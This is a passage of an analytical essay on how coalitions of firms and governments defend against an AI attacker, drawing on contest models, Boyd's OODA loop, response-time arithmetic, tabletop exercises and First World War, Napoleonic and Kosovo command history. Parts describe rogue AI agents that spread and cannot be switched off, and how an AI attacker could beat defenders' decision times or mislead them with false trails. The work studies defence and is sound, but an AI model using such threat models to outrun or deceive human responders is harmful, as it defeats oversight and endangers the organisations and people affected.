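In these examples the chance of a breach depends only on the defenders, but a real attacker chooses where to strike and how much to spend there. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analysed a contest over several fronts in which the attacker needs to win one and the defender has to hold them all. It found that having many fronts puts the defender at a considerable disadvantage, even if each is easier to defend than to attack. With enough fronts, the defender can expect no net gain and sometimes gives up without spending anything.

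*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) analyzes a contest in which the defender must hold every front and each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the spending there. With $n$ fronts, the defender's expected gain is zero if its prize for success is less than $n-1$ times the attacker's. If the prizes are equal and there are ten fronts, the defender spends anything on defense only one time in nine. Even a defender with a much larger prize often fails. With four fronts and prizes of 200 for the defender and 40 for the attacker, the defender outspends the attacker five to one on every front and wins each with a probability of five in six, but it holds all four only 48 percent of the time.

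Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play both this game and one in which the bigger spender on a front always wins it. In the second game, the best attack is to pick one front at random and ignore the others. The students played that game roughly as predicted. Attackers struck at most one front more than 80 percent of the time, and defenders covered all four about 90 percent of the time. In the first game, attackers should have spread their spending equally over all four fronts, but they attacked only one nearly 45 percent of the time. Still, in both games attackers spent more and defenders less when the attacker's prize doubled.

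The defender in these games is a single player with one budget, so its disadvantage has nothing to do with coordination. Putting ten firms under one commander would leave them with just as many fronts to defend. Chowdhury et al. (2016) replaced both players with groups and compared the highest effort among the attackers with the lowest among the defenders. They found that in every equilibrium, only one attacker is active, while all the defenders must make the same effort. Free riding does the attackers little harm because one good attempt is enough.

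Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, claim more broadly that exploiting a weakness typically takes less coordination and planning than a comprehensive defence. They offer this as part of a scheme for classifying AI risks and didn't measure it. The formal models also treat one breach as total defeat. This fits an attacker who wants to steal one file that every member holds, but fits much less well if the attacker has to get through several segments in turn or if the defenders can restore what they lose.

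### Abandonment and entrapment

Members may also hold back because they are unsure of each other. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears among allies: abandonment, when an ally leaves or fails to help, and entrapment, when an ally drags a country into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. A firm promise makes abandonment less likely, but it can make entrapment more likely because the ally may take risks it would otherwise have avoided. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia partly because it feared losing its only dependable ally, and within weeks it was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

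In the hospital case, fear of abandonment gives the hospital a reason to keep quiet about an intrusion, since the bank and the cloud company might respond by cutting it off. The cloud company has to consider entrapment, because if it promises to disconnect customers whenever a partner raises the alarm, it may shut down a hospital over the partner's mistake. It therefore keeps its promise vague, which gives the hospital more reason to doubt that help would come. Similar fears may have contributed to AI companies' late notifications in the 2026 incidents, though delays can have other causes. The coalition could guarantee help to any member that reports an intrusion within a day. The hospital would then have a reason to report early, but the companies that had to help would have good reason to worry about how much they had committed to.

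### Organizations that adopt defences late

The weakest members of a real coalition would probably be ordinary firms with old software and few security staff, which Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

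Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect may have made sense for the firms themselves. Skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, and a firm rarely pays for the losses of customers whose data it leaks. AI changes the calculation by replacing some of the attackers' labour. If breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of expert time and yields $3,000 on average, nobody tries it, but if an AI system can do it for $500, the firm becomes a target without having changed anything. Varian's paper closes with a model in which the same switch occurs. As long as the attacker's cost of effort relative to its prize is higher than the defender's ratio, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep it away. Once the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything it can.

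Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to find and exploit weaknesses sooner, so that even today's best practice would be too slow. They think many firms will invest more only after suffering serious damage. The survey figures measure what firms did, but the predicted surge in attacks is inferred from costs. The figures also can't show how much of the neglect is free riding, because a firm that had never thought about its partners would look the same in the survey as one that was relying on them.

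In the most recent theoretical work on the problem, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee modelled institutions that all run AI agents built on the same underlying model. They proved that when harm can spread between institutions and each decides for itself, all of them invest too little in prevention. The shortfall grows in proportion to how far the harm can spread, which they treat as a reason for regulation. These results are theorems from a preliminary paper whose numbers are only illustrative. The paper's conclusion that monitoring can't stop an irreversible harm depends on the assumption that no review can intercept the harmful action in time.

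Nagaraj and Lee also point out that segmentation hinders an attack that moves from one institution to the next but can't remove a flaw that all of them share. Suppose ten fully separated firms each have an independent one-in-twenty chance of a breach in a given year. An attacker will practically never get into all ten. If all ten rely on one AI model that has a one-in-twenty chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the attacker can expect to find a way into every firm about once in twenty years, despite the separation. Nagaraj and Lee propose limiting how many institutions depend on any one model before a flaw appears.

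## Speed and the time institutions take to decide

Once an attack has started, a coalition has to use the staff, alarms and spare machines it already has, and how quickly it uses them may decide whether it wins. The commenters who doubted Drexler's model described this in terms of OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loops, an idea from the American fighter pilot John Boyd.

### What Boyd claimed

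Boyd thought that anyone in a fight repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Orienting means using training, experience and habit to make sense of what one has seen. In the hospital case, an analyst at the bank observes some extra scanning. If she has read about a similar intrusion, she may recognise the scanning as part of something larger, but otherwise she will probably take it for everyday noise. She then decides whether to block the traffic, and acts.

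Boyd published very little and presented his ideas in lectures with hundreds of slides. According to INFORMS (2010), an association of operations researchers, people often reduce these ideas to the rule that the shorter loop always wins. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, objects that Boyd never claimed that going through any loop more quickly gives a decisive advantage. But the slides, reproduced in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, are closer to the popular version than Richards's objection suggests. On one slide, Boyd writes that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversaries or, better yet, get inside their loop.

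Boyd's reason, given on the same slide, is that a side that changes what it is doing quickly and unpredictably is hard to read, so its opponents keep acting on an outdated picture and become confused. Tempo therefore matters relative to the opponent's, as *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) emphasizes, and changing rhythm can work as well as keeping a fast one. Grant Hammond writes in his introduction to the slides that a good strategist knows when to slow down.

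An AI attacker could confuse a coalition in this way without acting quickly. If it left a false trail at the hospital pointing to a dismissed employee, the hospital might call the police while the bank went looking for a foreign hacker. It may be harder for the coalition to confuse the attacker. Richards attributes part of the effect to people's built-in tendency to freeze when threatened, which software may lack. The defenders could still feed the attacker false information, for example through decoy servers.

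### Why the claim is hard to test

Boyd's slides illustrate the idea with the German invasion of France in 1940, the contest between American F-86 and Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters over Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. He chose cases in which the quick side won, so they can't show how often quick sides lose. The Korean case is also less clear because much of the American lead may have come from better-trained pilots. *Non-Book Review*, an online essay on Boyd's lectures, gives a typical estimate of two MiGs lost for each F-86, but a ratio only slightly better than one to one against the more experienced MiG pilots.

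Richards cites a finding by the political scientist Stephen Biddle that since 1900 the larger force has won about 60 percent of the time, and the more technologically advanced force about half the time. A similar figure for the side that decides faster would be much harder to produce, because historians would need to know when each commander noticed a threat, understood it and made up his mind, which is harder to establish than troop numbers. Richards also writes that anyone who produces confusion and collapse in an opponent is operating inside its loop, however one draws the loop. If being inside the loop is defined by its result, no battle could count against the theory.

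The historian Roger Spiller raised another objection in an essay he sent to Boyd in about 1981. He thought Boyd had based his view of war on air combat, where there is little of the friction that hampers armies on land. Boyd replied in the margins, and a book from Marine Corps University prints his replies in an appendix. He insisted that air combat was more complicated than Spiller thought, and that the loop had come from test flights of the YF-16 and YF-17 in the 1970s, not from Korea. Both accounts trace the idea to aircraft flown by one person, who does all four steps alone and doesn't need legal approval from another organization before each maneuver. The theory may therefore fit a single AI attacker better than it fits the coalition.

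Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes, doubted that organizations observe, orient, decide and act in a loop. If they did, an army division would need 36 hours or more for each loop, since planning an operation takes at least 12 hours and carrying it out apparently takes 24. Divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster because they observed, oriented and acted continuously and made decisions only occasionally.

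### A race against the point of no return

Most of these disputes don't affect the race between the coalition's response and the attacker's time to the point of no return, $T_a$. If both clocks start with the attacker's first move, the coalition's time is the sum of its six steps, and the defence holds when

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{recognise}} + t_{\text{share}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{authorise}} + t_{\text{act}} < T_a.$$

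The middle column of the table below gives hypothetical figures for the hours the coalition in the hospital case needs. The last column gives the hours for an imaginary single owner of all four organizations, which has the same alarms and analysts but needs no outside permission.

| Step | Coalition | Single owner |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 | 20 |
| Recognise | 10 | 10 |
| Share | 6 | 0 |
| Decide | 12 | 2 |
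| Authorise | 24 | 0 |
| Act | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 76 | 36 |

If the attacker needs 72 hours, the coalition loses by four hours and the single owner wins by 36. Both lose if the attacker needs 30 hours, and both win if it needs 100. Dividing the defence among several bodies therefore changes the outcome only when the attacker's time, $T_a$, is between 36 and 76 hours. This range might be wider in practice, because a single owner's staff could see all four clues and would probably recognise the intrusion sooner.

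The attacker's speed at any one task matters only if it brings the point of no return closer. An AI system that writes code a thousand times faster than a person still loses to this coalition if it has to spend five days copying a large file over a slow connection. Completing more rounds than the coalition helps the attacker only if it can use the extra rounds to shorten $T_a$ or to undo what the defenders have done.

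Nobody would know $T_a$ in advance, which makes the boundary less sharp. Suppose the attacker needs 72 hours on average but is equally likely to finish in any given hour if it hasn't finished already. The coalition, which needs 76 hours, then wins 35 percent of the time, and the single owner, which needs 36, wins 61 percent. Each hour the defenders save slightly raises their chance of winning, even if they still take longer than the attacker's average.

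Storr's point about overlapping work also applies here, because the sum is correct only if each step waits for the one before. If the hospital's lawyers prepare the data-sharing agreement while the analysts are still working out what happened, the six hours of sharing fall within the ten hours of recognition. The total drops to 70 hours without anyone working faster, and the defenders finish before an attacker that needs 72.

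Hurrying is less useful if it leads to a wrong picture. Suppose the analysts guess after two hours instead of investigating for ten, and the guess is right only half the time. A right guess cuts the total from 76 hours to 68. After a wrong one, the coalition shares, decides, authorises and acts against the wrong machines, discovers the mistake at hour 68, and has to investigate properly and repeat the other steps, finishing at hour 124. The average is 96 hours, 20 more than without guessing. Richards mentions a similar finding about car design, where a company can finish sooner by delaying decisions until it won't need to revisit them.

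The better approach can depend on how long the particular attacker needs rather than on the average. A coalition that guesses wins half the time whether the attacker needs 72 hours or 100, while a careful coalition always loses in the first case and always wins in the second. Deciding faster on worse information is therefore a reasonable gamble when careful work would certainly be too late, and a bad one when there is time to investigate. Defenders may not know which situation they are in.

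### Getting approval from twelve bodies

Authorisation was the longest step in the example, and its length depends heavily on the coalition's decision rule. Suppose 12 bodies must consider a plan to shut down a data centre. All will eventually agree, but each takes one day on average to answer, independently of the others. Their answering times follow an exponential distribution, so a body that hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next hour as it was in the first.

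If a coordinator asks them one after another, approval takes 12 days on average. If the coordinator asks all of them at once, the first answer arrives after a twelfth of a day, because any of 12 bodies might send it. The next takes an eleventh of a day, the one after that a tenth, and so on. Getting $k$ approvals from $n$ bodies therefore takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-k+1} \text{ days.}$$

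Waiting for all 12 members to answer takes 3.1 days, while waiting for seven, a bare majority, takes 0.8. Most of the wait under unanimity is for the slowest five, who add 2.3 days, including a full day for the last one.

| Rule | 12 bodies | 24 bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in turn, all must agree | 12 days | 24 days |
| Ask together, all must agree | 3.1 days | 3.8 days |
| Ask together, a bare majority is enough | 0.8 days | 0.8 days |

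If the coordinator asks all members at once, doubling the membership adds less than a day to the decision, even when everyone must agree. Under majority rule it adds nothing, because a larger group also has more members who answer quickly. Switching from unanimity to majority rule can therefore save more time than removing half the members. It also makes the coalition more likely to meet a deadline. The chance of having all 12 approvals within two days is about 17 percent, while the chance of having at least seven is over 99 percent.

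Majority rule loses part of its advantage if one particular member has to agree. Suppose any seven approvals are enough as long as one comes from the cloud company, which controls the switch. The average time to a decision rises from 0.8 days to 1.2, because the other six approvals often arrive before the company's. If several members can each veto action on their own systems, the delay moves back toward that of unanimity, whatever the coalition's voting rule. The Conficker group faced this problem with the national registries, because a majority of registries could not block domain names in a country whose registry refused.

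The example assumes that the 12 bodies' delays are independent. If all of them are slow for the same reason, such as a public holiday, their answers will tend to arrive together. In the extreme case, all the answers arrive at the same moment, after a day on average, and requiring 12 takes no longer than requiring seven. Asking the bodies in turn also lets each one read the earlier answers before giving its own, a benefit the example leaves out. A regulator, for instance, may refuse to sign until the hospital has confirmed that its patients are safe.

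### Moving decisions outward

Military researchers have looked for ways to avoid most of these requests. David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who worked with the US defence department's research programme on command and control, argued in *Power to the Edge* (2003) that armed forces were still organized for an age when information was scarce, with reports going up to headquarters and orders coming down. They wanted to give information and the right to decide to people at the "edge" of the organization, where it meets the outside world. Units would post what they knew where everyone could find it, instead of sending it to whoever they thought needed it. With a common view of events and a shared aim, they could adjust to one another without waiting for orders. Boyd had wanted something similar. In his final drawing of the loop, most actions follow directly from orientation, without an explicit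 decision.

In a later book, *Understanding Command and Control* (2006), Alberts and Hayes described any command arrangement by three things: who may decide, who talks to whom, and who gets which information. In 2010 a NATO research group published a model that used these to define five levels. At the lowest, "conflicted" level, the members of a coalition pursue their own plans and get in each other's way. At the "de-conflicted" level they divide up the territory or the tasks to avoid this. At the "coordinated" level they link their separate plans, and at the "collaborative" level they make one plan together. At the "edge" level they share information so widely that they can adjust to each other continuously. The group regarded a coalition as mature if it could recognise which approach a situation required and switch to it, and didn't recommend the edge level for everything.

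The race model supports this caution. If the supplier, the hospital and the bank each know which accounts to close, dividing the work takes a few messages and may be done in an hour. Planning together would add delay without improving the result. But if no member knows what is happening, dividing the work early means that each protects itself against the part it can see, and nobody finds out how the parts connect.

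The defence department's programme built a computer-based experiment called ELICIT to compare hierarchies with networked groups. Seventeen players had to work out who was planning a fictional terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. The software dealt out 68 short clues, four to each player, so nobody could solve it alone. In the hierarchical version, a coordinator ran four teams, each with a leader and three members, and each team handled one of the four questions. Members could read only their own team's web page, while the coordinator could read all four. In the networked version there were no leaders and everyone could read every page.

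A team of four began with at most 16 of the 68 clues, so it usually depended on other teams to pass on theirs. The players were mostly students and military officers. In the published trials, networked groups generally spread the clues more widely and often did better at finding the answer, though there were few groups and their results varied a good deal.

In ELICIT, as in the hospital case, several people hold different clues to one event, but the game leaves out much of what would slow a real coalition. All 17 players wanted the same thing, had a working link to each other and could share every clue without legal risk. The game also ended when the players had recognised the plot, so it didn't test authorising or carrying out a response. Its results suggest that a hierarchy can lose time in the recognise and share steps by restricting who sees what. They can't show how much time a hospital,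 a bank and a cloud company would save by becoming a network, since most of their delay might come from the steps ELICIT doesn't include.

### Exercises with officials

Tabletop exercises cover the later steps. The one closest to an attack by a rogue AI is Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND, an American research organization, ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. RAND reported on the runs that October in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In each two-hour run, the players acted as cabinet-level members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a course of action to the president. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The third group had no current or former principals (senior leaders of the kind the players were portraying), and nine of its 12 members were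 junior analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players had to choose a response and find a way to prevent further attacks. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

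In all four runs, the players spent part of the first turn debating who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If the attacker was China, they favoured treating the attack as an act of war and moving forces to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in shutting down networks. A wrong answer would have misdirected the coalition's efforts and might have driven away a member it needed.

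The players found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down only the dangerous ones, or how to arrange a shutdown with the companies that owned them. Many thought that by the second turn it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. Identifying the attacker quickly wouldn't have solved this, because they would still have had no means of switching it off.

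Identification had the same effect in exercises about hostile states. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding (2025) reports on mock cabinet meetings held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks had to respond to three scenarios: a winter blackout probably caused by Russia, a poisoned water supply in Chicago that analysts linked to China with low confidence, and an Iranian attack that broke the Hoover Dam and killed thousands. At the end, the organizers asked whether the United States was at war. Six of 10 players said yes in the Russian game, nine of 11 in the Chinese game and eight of nine in the Iranian game.

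The players in the Russian game had the least certain information and were the most hesitant. Two private security companies disagreed about who the attacker was, and the National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. The attack had also passed through computers in the United States, which complicated the agency's legal authority to investigate. One player described the need to "hurry up and wait". In the Iranian game, where intelligence agencies were confident about who the attacker was, the players moved immediately to military retaliation.

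Harding warns against reading too much into this comparison, because the Iranian attack also killed far more people and came from a weaker enemy. Either difference could explain the quicker response. In the Chinese game, most players were ready to say they were at war despite low confidence about the water attack, because China was already blockading Taiwan. Harding proposes another 30 to 40 games that would vary one factor at a time. The *Cyber ShockWave Report*, from an American simulation in 2010, had already described the difficulty of identifying the responsible parties as a particular obstacle to a response.

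These players needed to identify the attacker mostly because they were considering retaliation. A coalition that only wants to stop an intrusion can cancel a stolen password without knowing who stole it. Even if the players had identified the attacker, they could not have retaliated quickly, because those with cyber expertise in the Russian game said a counterattack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks to prepare. In the race model, that preparation is part of the act step, and faster agreement among the members would not have shortened it.

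RAND's European exercises show that officials can also lose time when the attacker's identity matters less. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost the influence it had over the first company.

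The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also depended on the developer to tell them how dangerous its model was. They considered international negotiations necessary, but these were too slow for the crisis. They wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand, though this has drawbacks too. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the US Naval War College also examined when a cyberattack becomes a national emergency, in a 2017 wargame with private companies.

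CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a more recent CSIS exercise, held on 21 July 2026, in which an AI agent played Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan. Members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington. The agent had learned from Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

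The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. When the American team protected the main transport hubs, it attacked the software and service companies that connected them. In the last of the three moves, it targeted the data that logistics systems use to forecast demand and schedule cargo. CSIS measured its success less by permanent damage than by how much time it could gain for China. The agent tried to make the defenders take longer to respond, first by delaying their action and then by corrupting the information they would act on. This is close to Boyd's advice, but the rules gave each side the same number of moves, so none of the agent's success came from acting more often.

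### What an exercise can't measure

All these exercises are weak evidence about real timing, because their designers decided how much time passed. In Robot Insurgency, one week passed between the turns, and the players then learned the attacker's identity from the scenario, regardless of what they had done. This doesn't show whether a real investigation would take six hours or six months. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what questions officials would ask and what capabilities they would want, and it is better evidence about those.

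Real decisions could take longer than the games suggest. The players sat in one room with an expert to brief them, and nobody had to track down an engineer at night or wait for a company's lawyers. The American players also represented one government, so Robot Insurgency and the CSIS games hardly tested the exchange of information between independent firms and states. The Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* quotes an expert who said that a game can't reproduce the emotional pressure of war.

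Real officials might also be faster, because they would have staffs, existing plans and secret intelligence, and some would have dealt with similar incidents before. When researchers who want to hear every disagreement give a group two hours to discuss a problem, the group may well spend all of it on something a minister would settle in ten minutes. Measured response times have to come from real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, where the attackers acted without waiting for the defenders to respond.

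## Coherence with and without a single commander

A coalition can act in time and still fail because its members' actions undo each other. In March 1918 the British and French armies stood side by side in northern France. If a German attack pushed both back, the British had good reason to retreat toward the Channel ports, which supplied them, and the French toward Paris. Together, these retreats would have opened a gap for the Germans to march through. Coherence required at least one army to put its own interests at risk to keep the line whole.

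Coalitions can achieve this in three main ways. Under unity of command, one person has authority over all the forces and can order either army to close the gap. Under unity of effort, separate commands work toward an agreed aim without a common superior, so the two generals have to negotiate who will close it. Members can also agree beforehand on a rule that each can follow alone, such as keeping contact with the neighbouring army whatever else they have to give up. The methods differ mostly in what members must do once the fighting starts. A commander's subordinates wait for orders, equal partners negotiate, and an army with a rule only has to recognise the situation it covers.

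### Foch's appointment in 1918

Britain and France fought for more than three and a half years without a common commander. *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2022) describes the first months. Lord Kitchener, the British war secretary, told Sir John French, who led the British force, that his command was "entirely an independent one", but Joseph Joffre, the French commander, believed he had authority over everybody. Before the Battle of the Marne in September 1914, Joffre had to visit Sir John repeatedly and plead for his help, and the dispute delayed the offensive and gave the Germans more time to prepare. Once the battle began, Sir John chose to follow Joffre's lead, but he took back full control of his army afterwards.

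In October Joffre accepted that Sir John would command all the British troops in the area and General Ferdinand Foch all the French ones. At the First Battle of Ypres their troops were so mixed together that, as a British general wrote, "no order can be issued without the other's approval", but they held the line. Two equal commanders could therefore fight a coherent battle, although they had needed weeks of arguments and a near-failure on the Marne to learn how.

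The allies later planned a pool of common reserves. To see why, suppose each army keeps 10 divisions behind its own front, and stopping a major attack takes 15. Neither army can stop the attack alone, but together they can if someone is able to send one army's reserves to the other's front. According to the American commander John Pershing's report, available on USGenNet, the reserves were not available when the Germans attacked on 21 March 1918, and the plan failed.

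Roads to the Great War's *100 Years Ago* (2018) recounts that Douglas Haig, the British commander, called for a conference because the French commander, Philippe Pétain, was slow to send reinforcements and willing to give priority to Paris. The leaders met at Doullens on 26 March, five days after the offensive began. The French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, and the British representative, Lord Milner, quickly agreed on Foch. Haig and Pétain approved, and Clemenceau immediately put the decision in writing, according to Chemins de mémoire's *21 mars 1918*. The decision was quick partly because only two governments took part, and they didn't consult the Americans, Belgians or Italians.

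The Doullens agreement gave Foch authority only to coordinate the armies in agreement with their commanders, who were asked just to keep him informed. A second agreement, signed at Beauvais on 3 April and reprinted in Roads to the Great War's *Stained Glass Window at Doullens Town Hall* (2014), added the American government and gave him "the strategic direction of military operations". The national commanders kept tactical control, and each could appeal to his own government if he thought Foch's instructions endangered his army. Foch received the title of commander-in-chief on 14 April, according to the reference entry *Abbeville Conference*. The allies had reached unity of command in three steps over 19 days, and the national commanders still had the right to appeal.

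Historians can't easily separate Foch's effect from everything else that happened that spring. People were still disputing it later in newspaper letters preserved in the Australian war historian Charles Bean's *Diaries*. One writer claimed that the French moved their divisions only after Foch took charge. Robert Duché replied that 42 French divisions had gathered to help the British between 21 March and 3 April. Those dates fall on both sides of the Doullens meeting, so his figure doesn't settle whether the divisions moved before or after Foch took charge.

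Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, gives Foch's unified plan much of the credit for the Allied offensive that ended the war in November, though he acknowledges that large American and British reinforcements helped. The British and French had wanted to put American divisions into the line wherever they needed them, but Pershing wanted to wait until he could assemble a separate American force. He gave way under pressure from the German offensive, in return for assurances that his divisions would rejoin American corps as soon as possible.

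### The Trachenberg Plan

In 1813 the allies against Napoleon relied more on a rule. Napoleon had beaten the Russians and Prussians at Lützen and Bautzen in May, and both sides then accepted an armistice. During it, allied staff officers met at the palace of Trachenberg in Silesia, and on 12 July they settled on a plan for the autumn that assumed Austria would join them. Theatrum Belli's *Leipzig 1813 le chainon manquant* names the plan's reputed authors as Joseph Radetzky, the Austrian chief of staff, and Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, a former French marshal who had become crown prince of Sweden. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, credits Radetzky alone.

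History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813* summarizes the plan, under which three armies would each avoid fighting Napoleon in person, threaten his supply lines and attack his marshals. The plan relied on Napoleon being much more dangerous than his subordinates and unable to be in two places at once. If he marched against one army, it would fall back while the others advanced against the forces he had left behind. When he turned on them, the army that had retreated could advance again.

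An army commander could apply most of this once he knew who was in front of him. He didn't need to know what the other two armies were doing that day, which mattered because messages had to travel around the French. If a courier took three days each way, a general who asked headquarters whether to fight would wait six days for an answer, and Napoleon might have moved by then.

The plan worked best when the armies followed it. In August Blücher's army in Silesia retreated as Napoleon approached. After Napoleon left for Dresden, Blücher turned on Marshal Macdonald and beat him at the Katzbach on 26 August. Bernadotte's army defeated two other marshals, Oudinot at Grossbeeren on 23 August and Ney at Dennewitz on 6 September. But the largest allied army, coming from Bohemia, attacked Dresden, stayed to fight after Napoleon arrived, and lost badly on 26 and 27 August. The three armies converged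 on Leipzig in October and defeated Napoleon himself there, in a battle that the rule did not cover.

Under the rule, the allies still bargained and still had a commander. Bernadotte received an army of about 132,000 Russians, Prussians, Swedes and others, and in return promised to postpone his separate war with Denmark. Klemens von Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, insisted on an Austrian as supreme commander. The allied rulers had put aside their competing plans for postwar Europe only after agreeing that Napoleon threatened them all, and, as War on the Rocks points out, they still regularly interfered with their commander's work. The rule's simplicity may have helped by leaving them less to interfere with, but it is hard to say how much, since Austria's entry also gave the allies many more soldiers.

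A rule like this needs a test that each member can apply on its own. If an army can't tell whether Napoleon is nearby, it may retreat from a marshal it could have beaten. A reluctant ally can also use the rule as an excuse not to fight. And the planners had to see in advance which fact would matter most. By 1813 they had fought Napoleon for years, and they had several weeks of truce to think about it.

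### Nineteen governments and a target list

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanian population. The alliance expected to need about two days of strikes and had approved about 50 targets, but the bombing lasted 78 days. All 19 members had to consent to the campaign, and several governments helped decide on individual targets.

GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how NATO approved targets. Planners proposed each target to the commanding general. If it was sensitive or striking it might kill many civilians, it also needed higher review, which could involve the American political leadership, NATO's council and individual member governments. This often took another two weeks. Of 778 fixed targets that the general approved, 495 needed this review, and more than 150 were still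 waiting for it when the war ended. Later in the campaign, the general could approve fixed targets himself if he expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties.

The delays also disrupted plans that depended on hitting several targets together. Planners trying to stop production at an oil refinery submitted several targets there but got permission for only some, so the refinery kept partly running. Sometimes a government withdrew its approval when aircraft were already on the way. *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare* (Weitsman 2010) reports that crews repeatedly bombed minor targets in the first 40 days because they had no new ones. The Pentagon estimated that about 80 percent of the targets hit in the first month had been hit before. By June the list of approved targets had grown from 51 to 976.

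Weitsman notes that the United States, like the smaller European allies, delayed and refused targets, and that some targets had to pass a national legal review. The Americans kept information about their stealth aircraft and cruise missiles from their allies for fear of leaks, so American planes sometimes appeared on NATO radar without warning. The fear had some basis, since a French officer at NATO headquarters had passed parts of the plan to the Serbs in October 1998.

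General Wesley Clark of the United States, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, was the single commander throughout the Kosovo campaign, which Morey uses to illustrate unified command. But member governments restricted how he could use their forces. Some wouldn't let their pilots attack where the risk to civilians was high, and some kept their aircraft out of parts of Serbia. After the bombing ended in June, Russian troops moved toward the airport at Pristina, and Clark ordered the British general Michael Jackson to block the runways. Jackson refused, telling Clark that he wouldn't start World War III for him, and the British and American governments had to settle the dispute by telephone. Despite the formal unity of command, the coalition's coherence depended on whether its members agreed with each order.

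Some senior American officials told GAO that the war lasted two to three times as long as it would have without the concerns about alliance unity. By that estimate, it could have ended in 26 to 39 days. But the officials were comparing it with a different strategy, in which NATO would have struck bridges and government headquarters in Belgrade from the start. Faster approval of the targets NATO did choose might have saved much less time. Nobody can know whether the heavier attack would have made the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milošević, give in sooner.

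That strategy might not have been available either. Some officials doubted that NATO would have begun the campaign if some members had expected it to last almost three months. In one country, part of the governing coalition threatened to leave if NATO used ground troops. Thirteen of the 19 members contributed aircraft, although the United States supplied about 70 percent of them. The allies also provided airfields, permission to fly over their territory and most of the peacekeepers who went in afterwards. No member left, and NATO lost nobody in combat. According to RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, alliance politics made the operation possible but also made it relatively slow.

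Weitsman compares Kosovo with the 1991 Gulf War, which a newly assembled coalition fought under two parallel commands, one led by the American general Norman Schwarzkopf and the other by a Saudi general. Arab and Islamic forces stayed outside direct American control. A joint centre connected the two headquarters and gave officers somewhere to settle disagreements. Weitsman argues that standing alliances can fight less coherently than coalitions assembled for one war, because alliances design their procedures to keep members equal and content in peacetime, while a temporary coalition can fit its command to the task.

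Weitsman offers the two wars as illustrations rather than proof, and they differed in other ways. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait gave the Gulf coalition an obvious aim, and the enemy was weak. Coordination also sometimes failed under the coalition's parallel commands, and American forces killed as many British soldiers as the Iraqis did. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that coherence requires one commander, since the coalition with two did better on most of her measures.

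### Command structure and victory

Morey looked for a wider pattern in wars between states since 1816. He treated each side of a war as one case, giving 188 in all, and sorted the coalitions by the most integrated command they reached. Under independent commands, members agree on a plan and then fight separately. Under a joint command, a committee or several equal commanders direct the war together. Under a unified command, one person can give operational orders to every member's forces. The table shows how many entries in Morey's list of coalitions are of each type and his estimate of the chance of winning, adjusted for factors such as relative power and which side started the war.

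| Command | Entries in the list | Estimated chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 21% |
| Independent commands | 3 | 33% |
| Joint command | 10 | 49% |
| Unified command | 17 | 63% |

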